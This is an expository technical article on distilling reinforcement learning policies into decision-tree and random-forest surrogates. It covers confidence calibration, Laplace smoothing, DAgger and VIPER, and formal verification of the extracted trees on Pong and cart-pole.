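# Reliability of Tree and Forest Surrogates Distilled from Reinforcement Learning Policies

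## Background: copying a policy into a tree, and what confidence can mean

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns behaviour that earns more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state of the system. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about what it will do by reading its weights.

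Policy distillation trains a second, simpler model, called the surrogate, to copy such a network, called the teacher. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a random forest, which combines many trees. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual motives: the network may be too slow or too large for the hardware, a regulator may want safety guarantees that nobody can prove for it, or its users may want to know why it acts as it does.

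Trees are also attractive because they output, with each action, a number between 0 and 1 that the software labels a probability. If that number is 0.99 in some states and 0.6 in others, an operator could use it to decide where to trust the controller and where to switch to a simpler fallback. Whether this is reliable depends on what the number measures, which is less obvious than the label suggests. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list surrogate models among post hoc explanations and warn that such explanations can mislead.

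### States, actions, reward and return

The standard teaching example is cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged to it. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the specification in a widely used library of test problems, defines a state as four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are a push to the left and a push to the right, always with the same force. Every time step earns a reward of +1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or when 500 steps have passed, so the maximum score is 500.

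A policy should care about later rewards as well as the next one, so training maximises the expected return, which is a sum over the future:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Many teachers also estimate a Q-value for each action, meaning the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

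### Growing a tree from the teacher's decisions

The simplest way to collect examples for copying a teacher policy is behaviour cloning, which runs the teacher and records each state with the action the teacher took. But the copy's small mistakes lead it into states that the teacher never visited, and the training data contain no examples from those states. DAgger (dataset aggregation) fixes this by running the copy in later rounds and having the teacher label the states the copy reaches. A variant also weights each state by how harmful a wrong action would be there.

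In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared these methods by distilling existing neural policies into roughly 40,000 smaller ones (trees, linear rules and small networks) and scoring each by its average reward over 100 episodes. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on classic control tasks and simulated robots. The copies almost always matched their teachers on the classic control tasks, but fell short on average on the robots and Atari games, even with the best copying method.

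Once the examples exist, fitting a tree is ordinary supervised learning, and the usual algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees). CART starts with all the examples in one group and looks for the single question, of the form "is this variable below this threshold?", that best separates the actions. It scores each candidate by Gini impurity:

Gini = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of examples in the group with action k. A group in which every example has the same action scores 0.

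Suppose 100 cart-pole states reach a node, and the policy pushes left in 50 of them and right in the other 50. The impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.50, the maximum for two actions. Splitting on which way the pole leans might send 50 states down each branch, 40 with one action and 10 with the other, giving each branch an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. Splitting on which side of the track the cart is on might leave each branch with 30 states with one action and 20 with the other, for an impurity of 0.48. CART chooses the pole's lean because it gives the lower impurity, then repeats the search inside each branch until the groups are pure or it reaches a limit on depth or group size. It never revises an earlier split. The resulting tree is decent but seldom the best possible, so Vidal and Ferry class this greedy procedure as a heuristic.

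The groups at the bottom are the leaves. The questions lead each new state to one leaf, and the tree outputs that leaf's most common action. The leaf also determines the surrogate's confidence. *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation for scikit-learn, the most common software for this task, defines the probability of a class as the fraction of the leaf's training samples that belong to it.

A random forest grows many such trees and makes them differ on purpose. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which is a set of N examples drawn with replacement from the original N, and each split considers only a random subset of the variables. For a new state s the forest averages the M individual predictions:

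p(s) = (1/M) Σ pⱼ(s)

Some implementations average the leaf proportions, as here, and others count one vote per tree. The results can differ a good deal. If 60% of the examples in each tree's leaf are labelled "push right", averaging gives 0.60 and voting gives 1.00. Neither figure measures forest disagreement, a separate signal of how much the trees differ from one another.

### Fidelity, closed-loop performance and coverage

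Write π(s) for the teacher's action in state s, f(s) for the surrogate's action, and c(s) for the surrogate's confidence in it. Fidelity is the rate of agreement:

fidelity = P( f(s) = π(s) )

The probability is taken over states, so the figure is meaningless unless we know which states were used. Dahlin and colleagues measured it on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They laid a 100-by-100 grid over position and velocity and counted the cells in which the tree and the network chose the same action. A grid gives equal weight to states that the car visits constantly and states that it never reaches. Sampling states from the teacher's episodes would give a different number for the same tree, and sampling from the tree's episodes would give another.

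Closed-loop performance drops the comparison and asks how the surrogate fares when it runs the system:

closed-loop performance = E[ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ], with f choosing every action

High fidelity does not guarantee good performance. A cart-pole surrogate that agrees with its teacher in 99% of states still disagrees with it about five times in a 500-step episode. If the disagreements were independent, fewer than 1% of episodes would be free of them. Most are harmless because a balanced pole stays up after a wrong push, but a few that come at the wrong moment may not be.

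Good performance does not imply fidelity either. Dahlin and colleagues make this argument, and their MountainCar trees illustrate how weakly the two measures are related. As the ordinary trees grew from depth 2 to depth 9, their agreement with the network on the grid rose steadily, and trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the network's reward. But the gap between the tree's and the network's returns from the same starting states did not shrink with depth, and if anything it grew slightly. A tree can reach the goal just as fast by a somewhat different route, which is acceptable in a replacement controller but a problem when the tree is meant to explain the network.

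The surrogate need not answer everywhere. Given a confidence threshold τ, coverage is the share of states in which it does:

coverage(τ) = P( c(s) ≥ τ )

Raising τ normally increases fidelity on the remaining states, but the surrogate then gives no answer on the others. Fidelity on "confident" states should therefore be reported together with coverage, since 99.9% agreement on only 5% of the states is a modest achievement.

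### What a leaf's confidence is worth

The support of a leaf is the number of training examples behind it:

support(ℓ) = number of training states that end in leaf ℓ

A leaf's raw confidence doesn't show how many examples it is based on. If the teacher pushed right in 18 of a leaf's 20 examples, the leaf's raw confidence is 18/20 = 0.90. A leaf with only 2 examples, both pushes to the right, has a raw confidence of 2/2 = 1.00, so ranking by raw confidence places it above the leaf with 20.

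Provost and Domingos (2003), in *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, discuss exactly this problem and recommend a simple repair, the Laplace correction. With k examples of the chosen action among N in the leaf, and C possible actions, the estimate becomes

(k + 1) / (N + C)

This amounts to adding one imaginary example of every action before counting. An empty leaf gets 1/C, and real examples pull the estimate away from there. For cart-pole, with C = 2:

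| Examples in the leaf | Raw confidence | After Laplace smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 19/22 = 0.864 |
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 98 of 98 | 1.00 | 99/100 = 0.99 |

Smoothing reverses the order of the small leaf and the 20-example leaf. It also means that a leaf needs a minimum number of examples to reach a given confidence threshold. With two actions, a pure leaf needs 18 examples to reach 0.95 and 98 to reach 0.99. Smoothed confidence also depends on the number of actions. With ten actions, the leaf with 2 of 2 would drop to 3/12 = 0.25, which seems too cautious for two unanimous examples.

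Small pure leaves overstate confidence partly by chance. Suppose the teacher pushes right in only 70% of the states that a leaf covers. Two random examples will both show "right" 49% of the time, but twenty will all show it less than once in a thousand tries. CART adds to the overstatement because it tries many thresholds and keeps the ones that happen to separate the training examples cleanly, so the purity of a small leaf is partly a result of the search. If nothing stops the splitting, every leaf ends up pure and the tree has a confidence of 1.00 everywhere.

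Statisticians developed these corrections for medical and commercial problems, where two patients with identical measurements, for example, can have different outcomes. A teacher that always takes its top action gives the same answer for the same state, so a leaf is mixed only if it crosses a boundary where the teacher's action changes. A leaf that lies wholly on one side of that boundary merits 1.00 however few examples it holds, and the Laplace figure of 0.75 is then too low. The formula cannot distinguish such a leaf from one that crosses a boundary but whose few examples happen to agree. More data can distinguish them, and are easy to obtain here because the engineer can generate further states inside the leaf and query the teacher on each.

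Provost and Domingos tested smoothing on 25 public datasets and found that it improved the rankings produced by C4.5, a standard tree algorithm, on 21 of them, with two ties and two losses. Averaging many trees, each grown on its own bootstrap sample, helped even more and never hurt. They measured ranking by how often the model gives a random member of a class a higher probability than a random non-member. Squaring every probability would distort the probabilities without changing this score. The study is therefore good evidence that smoothing helps order leaves from more to less dependable, but it doesn't show whether a class given a smoothed probability of 0.9 is correct 90% of the time.

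They also found that keeping a tree small conflicts with keeping its confidence informative. Pruning, which trims a tree to a readable size, removes any split that does not change the predicted class. If two neighbouring leaves both predict "push right", one with confidence 0.99 and the other with 0.60, pruning merges them. The tree still chooses the same action, but it no longer shows where the copy was less confident.

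### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A surrogate is calibrated if its confidence matches the observed rate of agreement at every level:

P( f(s) = π(s) | c(s) = p ) = p, for every p

Of all the states in which it reports 0.9, it should agree with the teacher in about 90%. To check this, an analyst takes fresh states, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the actual rate of agreement. Here is an invented example with 1,000 states:

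| Confidence bin | States | Average confidence | Agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A reliability diagram plots the third column on the horizontal axis and the fourth on the vertical axis. Calibrated predictions fall on the diagonal x = y, as in the plots of *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026), and points below it indicate overconfidence. In this example, the two lower bins are almost on the diagonal and the top bin is well below it. An operator who accepts only actions with confidence of at least 0.9 gets 60% coverage. The surrogate disagrees with the policy in one in ten of the accepted states, although its confidence implies one in fifty.

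How to read such a plot depends on its axes. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) puts the true probability on the horizontal axis and the prediction on the vertical, so overestimates of high probabilities appear above the diagonal.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of states in each bin:

ECE = Σ (states in bin / all states) × | agreement − average confidence |

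For the table above, it is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.056. This value depends on the number of bins and can be misleading when there is little data. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment in which a perfectly calibrated model scored worse than a mediocre one on a small sample.

Calibration is also a weak property because it only constrains averages. A forecaster who gives the home team a 60% chance in every match is calibrated if home teams win 60% of the time, but the forecasts don't distinguish one match from another. Shaker and Hüllermeier point out that trees have the same problem, since all leaves with the same probability form one group and only the group's average has to be right. For example, two cart-pole leaves might both predict 0.90 and receive equally many states. In the leaf near the centre of the track, the surrogate always agrees with the teacher, while in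 the leaf near the edge it agrees 80% of the time. Their average agreement is 0.90, so the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration even though the errors are concentrated near the edge, where mistakes do the most harm.

### Are forests better calibrated than single trees?

Averaging across trees softens the all-or-nothing probabilities of individual leaves. Recent evidence on forest calibration is mixed, despite forests' reputation for being well calibrated, and much of it depends on how deep the trees grow.

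Shaker and Hüllermeier explain why depth matters by dividing a model's expected squared error into parts. Grouping loss comes from treating different cases alike, and calibration loss comes from estimating a leaf's proportions from too few examples. Finer leaves reduce grouping loss but increase calibration loss. The rest of the error is noise in the data that no model can remove. In their small worked example, a tree with no split has an expected error of 0.50, one sensible split reduces it to 0.38, and splitting until every leaf is pure raises it to 0.75. In simulations where they knew the true probabilities, forests of depth 4 were better calibrated than forests of depth 2 or 8. Calibration also improved when they increased the number of trees from 5 to 50 and from 50 to 500. A deterministic teacher adds no noise of its own, so the best depth for a surrogate is probably greater than these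 noisy examples suggest.

The probabilities from a forest of deep trees can also overfit the training data, which affects how far they can be trusted. In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) mapped the probabilities that forests gave to patients with ovarian tumours and found "spikes of probability" around individual training cases. Each case appears in about 63% of the bootstrap samples, so most of the trees are trained on it. On a score where 1 is perfect and 0.2 is random guessing, their forest reached 0.97 on its training patients and 0.56 on new ones. They advise against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities.

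An engineer can easily test a surrogate on near-copies of its training data by mistake. Consecutive cart-pole states are nearly identical, so if a random tenth of them is set aside for testing, most of those will closely match states in the training data. Holding out whole episodes avoids this.

A forest's predictions can also become more confident without any new evidence. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, a 2024 paper on rare outcomes, reports that when each split may choose among more variables, the trees are more alike and their averaged predictions move toward 0 or 1.

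Recalibration after training can help, though how much depends on the forest. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reduced a forest's ECE from 0.173 to 0.034 with isotonic regression, which refits the probabilities with a rising step function. On 30 real datasets, Shaker and Hüllermeier found no recalibration method that helped consistently, and a well-tuned forest generally did as well as the best of them. The most likely explanation for the difference is that recalibration has less to correct in a carefully tuned forest. Shaker and Hüllermeier did find that Laplace smoothing significantly improved ECE, although earlier work had found it harmful in forests. None of these studies copied a policy, so their results are a guide to what can go wrong with a surrogate forest but can't replace measuring its calibration directly.

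### Teacher certainty, surrogate confidence and safety

A surrogate's training labels are the teacher's actions, so its confidence, even when perfectly calibrated, estimates only the chance that it matches the teacher. People readily take it to mean two other things as well.

Teacher certainty is how strongly the teacher prefers its chosen action. A network that assigns 0.98 to "push right" and 0.02 to "push left" has a certainty of 0.98. An ordinary tree never sees this figure, because its training data record only which action won. The probability that an action is safe concerns the physical system instead:

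P( no limit crossed in the next H steps | state s, action a, then the policy f )

For cart-pole, the limits are 12° and 2.4 units, and H is how far ahead the operator chooses to look. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and any of them can be higher or lower than the others. The figures below are illustrative.

| Cart-pole state | Teacher certainty | Surrogate confidence | Chance that the pole stays up |
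|---|---|---|---|
| Pole nearly upright, in a broad region where the teacher slightly prefers "left" | 0.55 | 0.99 | close to 1 |
| Pole leaning a little, in a leaf that straddles the teacher's switch from "left" to "right" | 0.97 | 0.60 | close to 1 |
| Pole at 11.9° and falling fast to the right | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0 |

A surrogate's confidence can be well supported and well calibrated even when failure is unavoidable, as with the falling pole. The pole is moving so fast that the next step will carry it past 12° and end the episode whichever way the cart goes. Pushing right is still sensible, since it drives the cart back under the pole, and the teacher overwhelmingly prefers it. During DAgger training, early versions of the tree dropped the pole repeatedly, and the teacher labelled each of those last moments "push right". If the leaf holds 400 such examples, all with that label, Laplace smoothing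 gives a confidence of 401/402, or 0.998, and the tree would match the teacher's action about that often in new states.

No action could have helped in that state. Confidence can also be misleading where a better action exists and the teacher is wrong, because a faithful copy repeats the error with full confidence. Fitting a heavier pole can also create a mismatch. The four numbers that describe a state don't change, so the teacher's preference and the leaf's count stay the same, but the chance of keeping the pole up may be quite different.

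Surrogate confidence can still support a safety argument if someone has measured the teacher's safety separately. For a single decision, if the teacher's action is unsafe with probability ε and the surrogate matches the teacher with probability p, then the surrogate's action is safe with probability at least p − ε. With p = 0.98 and ε = 0.03, this lower bound is 0.95. Calibration, support and smoothing all help estimate p, but estimating ε requires records of what happened after the teacher acted. For the falling pole, ε is 1, so the bound is never above zero and guarantees nothing.

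## Atari Pong and cart-pole: trees extracted with the teacher's value estimates

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that copies a neural policy into a decision tree small enough to verify automatically. VIPER extends DAgger by using the teacher's Q-values to decide which of the tree's mistakes matter most. It became a standard baseline for later work on tree surrogates.

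### Why copies drift, and how DAgger corrects them

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human driver. The track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. Adding more laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and contained few examples of how to recover from a mistake. The same problem arose in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The copy sometimes walked right up to an obstacle and got stuck, because its training data had no examples of what to do that close.

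The damage can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits. The chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After the first mistake the copy may be in unfamiliar states until the episode ends, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives

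cost of copy ≤ cost of teacher + T²ε

With T = 500 and ε = 0.001, this allows up to 250 extra bad steps, compared with an expected 0.5 if mistakes did not compound. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the number of extra bad steps does grow this way.

In each round of DAgger, the teacher labels the states that the latest copy reached, and the engineer trains the next copy on all the examples collected so far. When a kart drifts to the edge, the missing examples are now added to the training data. After 15 rounds, the DAgger kart never fell off the track.

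The corresponding guarantee is

cost of copy ≤ cost of teacher + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate that any policy of the chosen type could reach on the states the successive copies visited, and u is the most reward that can be lost through one wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

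Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning can also achieve linear growth if it trains on the logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the teacher's action. Their main result covers deterministic teachers that use the same rule at every time step, and it assumes that some policy of the copy's type reproduces the teacher exactly. Small trees rarely meet that condition because their splits run parallel to the axes, while a network's boundaries between actions are usually slanted or curved. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proved that the number of axis-parallel rules needed to follow a slanted boundary grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compared the methods on tasks where the copy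 sees only part of the state, and found that error depended strongly on episode length for cloning and more weakly for DAgger. The old argument for DAgger therefore still mostly holds for tree surrogates.

### VIPER step by step

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad, although a wrong push in cart-pole does little harm unless the pole is about to fall. A small tree can't match the teacher everywhere, so it should be accurate where accuracy pays. VIPER works as follows:

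1. Run the current policy for M episodes and record each state with the action the teacher would take there. The current policy is the teacher in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Add the new examples to those from all earlier rounds.
3. Draw a fresh training set from the collection, picking each state s with probability proportional to a weight w(s).
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART.
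5. After N rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 are DAgger. The new part is the weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return from following the teacher from s onwards, and the minimum is over the available actions. If the teacher always takes its highest-valued action, w(s) is the gap between its best and worst action values. Suppose that in one cart-pole state the two pushes have values of 150 and 149, and in another they have values of 150 and 6. The weights are 1 and 144, so the second state will turn up 144 times as often in the training set. (Some teachers produce action probabilities and no Q-values. VIPER then uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which turns the weight into a measure of teacher certainty.)

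Resampling also changes the meaning of the action proportions in a VIPER tree's leaves, which no longer estimate fidelity to the teacher. Suppose a leaf covers 100 recorded states. The teacher pushes right in 90 of them, each with weight 1, and left in the other 10, each with weight 40. After resampling, the expected share of "left" is 400/490, or 0.82. The tree therefore pushes left with a confidence of 0.82, but agrees with the teacher in only 10% of the leaf's recorded states. Pushing left may well be the right decision, since mistakes matter more in the ten heavily weighted states.

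Resampling also inflates the number of observations that appear to support a leaf. A single critical state may appear 98 times in the resampled data, and a pure leaf made of those 98 copies would have a Laplace-smoothed confidence of 0.99 based on one observation. Bastani and colleagues do not use leaf confidence, so these problems do not affect their results. An engineer who wants a confidence figure from such a tree should run fresh states through it and count how often each leaf agrees with the teacher, without weighting the states.

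### The performance bound

The theory behind VIPER concerns Q-DAgger, a version of DAgger that multiplies each mistake by w(s). Bastani and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, one of its policies very probably satisfies

return lost ≤ Tε_w + a lower-order term

where ε_w is the smallest average weighted error that any policy of the chosen type could reach on the states visited during training. The factor u has disappeared from the formula, although the cost of mistakes has really just moved inside ε_w, where each state counts at its own price. DAgger's bound multiplies every mistake by the price of the worst one.

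In an invented example with T = 200, a mistake lowers the return by up to 200 in a critical state and by 1 elsewhere. A tree is always right in the critical states and wrong in 2% of the states it visits. DAgger's bound on the lost return is 200 × 200 × 0.02 = 800, which is useless because the maximum return is 200. Q-DAgger's bound is 200 × 0.02 × 1 = 4. If the tree's mistakes were in critical states instead, Q-DAgger's bound would be as bad as DAgger's.

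The guarantee supports VIPER less than it appears to. It needs a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so Bastani and colleagues describe their tree-fitting loop as a heuristic. It also assumes that the Q-values are correct, whereas a trained network only estimates them. The number of rounds it requires grows with the square of T and the square of the largest weight. For T = 200 and a largest weight of 200, that is more than a billion rounds, ignoring constants, while the Pong experiment used 80.

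### A policy that nearly always agrees and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a small problem in which choosing a policy by fidelity gives the wrong one. Its states form a line from −k to k, and the controller starts at 0. With k = 9, there are T = 3(k + 1) = 30 steps. Moving down from state −8 leads to an exit with a reward of 30. State 9, at the right-hand end, has a reward of 30 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. No other state has a reward. Moving left from −9, or choosing an action that is unavailable in the current state, ends the episode.

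The teacher walks left to −8, moves down and collects 30. It would also go left from states 1 to 8, because there is always time to walk back. Suppose only two copies are possible, one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| States visited before the end | 0, −1, …, −9 | 0, 1, …, 9 |
| Disagreements with the teacher | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
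| Return | 0 | 30 − α |
| Return lost | 30 | α |

The copy that always goes left matches the teacher everywhere except at −8, where it walks past the exit. The copy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher at every state from 0 to 8, but eight of those nine disagreements lose nothing, because a teacher that took over at the next state could still turn round and collect 30. Only the step from 8 to 9 reduces the return, by α. Adding up these losses along a copy's own path gives exactly the total return it loses, which is 30 for the first copy and α for the second. Bastani and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

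The example supports VIPER less directly than it seems to, because the calculation above uses the action the copy takes, while VIPER's weight uses the worst action available. In this problem, moving down anywhere except at −8 ends the episode with no reward, so the gap between the best and worst actions is 30 in every state from −8 to 8. "Always left" therefore makes one mistake of weight 30 and "always right" makes nine, so the useless policy again has the lower total. This problem can arise only with three or more actions, because with two, as in cart-pole, a wrong action is always the worst one. Later methods changed this weighting.

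### Pong: tree size and robustness at a point

For Atari Pong, the teacher was a deep Q-network that played from the screen image and won every game 21–0. The tree received seven numbers extracted from the image, describing the position and motion of the ball and paddle, and chose between up, down and stay. With 80 rounds of 10 games each, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that also scored a perfect 21.0 on average. Plain DAgger needed far larger trees to reach the same scores:

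| Average score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree of 769 nodes is small for a computer, but a person would find it hard to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to VIPER. It argues that one can always trace the rules behind a given action, but nobody can work through a deep tree in their head.

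Nobody had a mathematical model of the Atari game, so Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree would win. They instead checked the tree's robustness, which can be done with the tree alone. A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if it chooses the same action in every state whose variables all lie within ε of those of s₀.

This is easy to compute for a tree. Each leaf covers a box defined by the thresholds on the path to it. The distance from s₀ to a box is the largest change that any single variable needs to reach it, and the answer is the smallest distance to a leaf with a different action. Suppose s₀ is (3, 5) and exactly two leaves have a different action. One covers the states where the first variable is at least 4 and the second at least 7. Reaching it takes changes of 1 and 2, so its distance is 2. The other covers the states where the first variable is at most 1.5, so its distance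 is 1.5. The tree is therefore robust at s₀ up to 1.5.

At five randomly chosen Pong states, the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took less than 3 seconds to compute. Bastani and colleagues also trained a network on the same seven variables and analysed it with Reluplex, a leading verification tool for networks at the time. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Five states are too few to judge how robust the Pong tree is in general, but the difference in speed is large enough to be convincing.

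Robustness differs from confidence because a state can lie in a pure leaf with thousands of examples and still be very close to a threshold where the action changes. A robust action can also be wrong. A tree that always moved the paddle up would be robust everywhere, even in states where it should move down.

### Toy Pong: a proof and a counterexample

Bastani and colleagues wrote their own version of Pong with known physics so that they could prove a property related to winning. A ball bounces without friction off the top and sides of the screen, and the controller slides a paddle along the bottom. The game ends if the ball gets past the paddle. A neural teacher and a 31-node VIPER tree both averaged the maximum of 250 steps over 50 games.

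Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. They assumed that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and that its vertical speed never falls below a fixed minimum. They then only had to show that the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, because the same reasoning applies again from there. The tree and the ball's motion are both linear within each of a finite number of regions, so the claim can be written as a logical formula made of linear inequalities. They gave the formula's negation to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas. If no such values exist, the claim is proved.

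Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. This failure had not appeared in the 50 perfect games. A test of that length can miss failures, since a controller that fails in 5% of games still has about an 8% chance of completing 50 without one. The original network did not fail from that starting position, so the copying had introduced the error. The network might have had other failures, but nobody could check for them.

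Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One added a node at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the troublesome region, and the other lengthened the paddle slightly. With either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses, and every check took less than 5 seconds. Researchers still distil networks into trees to prove properties of them, as in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026).

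### Cart-pole: computing a region of attraction

The cart-pole experiments used episodes of 200 steps. In the first experiment, the controller had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right. A tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) scored a perfect 200. Z3 then proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays within its limit, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the physics.

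Bastani and colleagues next checked for stability, which means that the system returns to its goal and settles there. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it does so. They trained another network and extracted another tree, this time without the drift to the right. The tree again scored 200, which requires only that the pole stay up for 200 steps, not that it come to rest. Neither the tree nor the network was stable.

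They therefore replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical control method that computes its actions from a model of the system. The resulting tree had three nodes and achieved a perfect score. Each leaf held a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed push.

The proof looks only at the leaf that contains the goal, where the cart is centred and still and the pole upright. It relies on a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy: it is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. A one-variable example shows the idea. Suppose that under the leaf's formula the state changes at the rate

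ds/dt = −s + s³

The function V(s) = s² changes at the rate 2s(−s + s³) = −2s²(1 − s²), which is negative whenever s is between −1 and 1 and not zero. Every trajectory that starts in that interval therefore converges to 0, and the interval is the region of attraction. If the state starts at 2, it grows without bound.

For cart-pole, V is a quadratic function of the four state variables, V(s) = sᵀPs. An optimisation program chooses the matrix P so that V decreases under a linear approximation of the system. A second program searches for the largest number ρ such that V still decreases, under a more accurate approximation, at every state where V(s) ≤ ρ. After 3.9 seconds, the result was ρ = 3.75. This certifies at least every state where all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. That range, about ±1.7° for the pole's angle, is somewhat narrower than the ±0.05 range from which the paper's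 cart-pole episodes start.

The formula in the central leaf applies only inside that leaf, so Bastani and colleagues take the part of the region that lies within it. Strictly, this needs one more condition, because a trajectory could leave the leaf on its way to the goal and come under another leaf's formula, for which nothing has been proved. Choosing ρ small enough for the whole region to fit inside the leaf would rule this out.

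The certificate also depends on approximated physics, because Bastani and colleagues replaced the true equations of motion with a fifth-degree polynomial that is very accurate near the goal and less so further away. An approximation can make unsafe states appear safe. In the one-variable example, dropping the s³ term leaves ds/dt = −s, for which every starting state appears safe.

The calculation of the region of attraction uses the leaf's boundaries, its formula for the force and the equations of motion, but not the leaf's confidence. Two leaves with the same formula and boundaries would have the same region of attraction, even if one were fitted to ten examples and the other to ten million. An accurate copy of the unstable network could have had nearly perfect confidence throughout and still had no region of attraction.

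### After VIPER: weighting by advantage

Researchers now use VIPER mainly as a baseline. Its trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that better trees of the same size exist. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that a small tree wastes its few splits imitating details of a complicated policy. One response, proposed in *SPOT* (2025), is to optimise the tree's return directly, without a teacher. Other researchers kept the teacher but changed how they weighted its decisions.

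Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, replaced VIPER's single weight per state with a separate cost for every action. The cost comes from the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the action of a deterministic teacher and negative for anything worse. Their tree-growing algorithm chooses splits to minimise

Σ [ −A(s, f(s)) + α × (1 if f(s) ≠ π(s), otherwise 0) ]

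where f(s) is the tree's action, π(s) the teacher's, and α a penalty for disagreeing at all. This corrects the flaw that the two-policy example exposed, because a harmless alternative now costs almost nothing even when some third action would be disastrous. The method also works from a fixed set of recordings of the teacher, so nobody has to run half-trained trees on a real machine.

The penalty is needed because such recordings bring back the drift problem. In the two-policy example, the teacher visits only states from 0 to −8, and going right loses no reward in any of them. If state 9 had no reward, going right would still lose none in those states, although a copy that always went right would earn zero. Each wrong step looks harmless because its effect is calculated as if the teacher took over afterwards, which never happens. The penalty keeps the tree close enough to the teacher for the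 recorded states to remain relevant.

Li and colleagues' average returns on CartPole, where the maximum is 200, fit this account:

| Maximum nodes | Behaviour cloning | VIPER's weights, teacher's states only | Advantage only | Advantage and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |

Without the penalty, small trees performed very poorly and the 31-node tree performed best of all. Across three tasks and six tree sizes, some version of the new method came first in 15 of 18 comparisons. This count overstates its lead, because Li and colleagues compared four versions of it with one of each rival and chose α by looking at the returns. On Pong, with trees limited to size 80, their method performed about as well as full VIPER and visited states more like the teacher's. VIPER restricted to the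 teacher's states had equivalent fidelity but scored −7.6, compared with 21.0.

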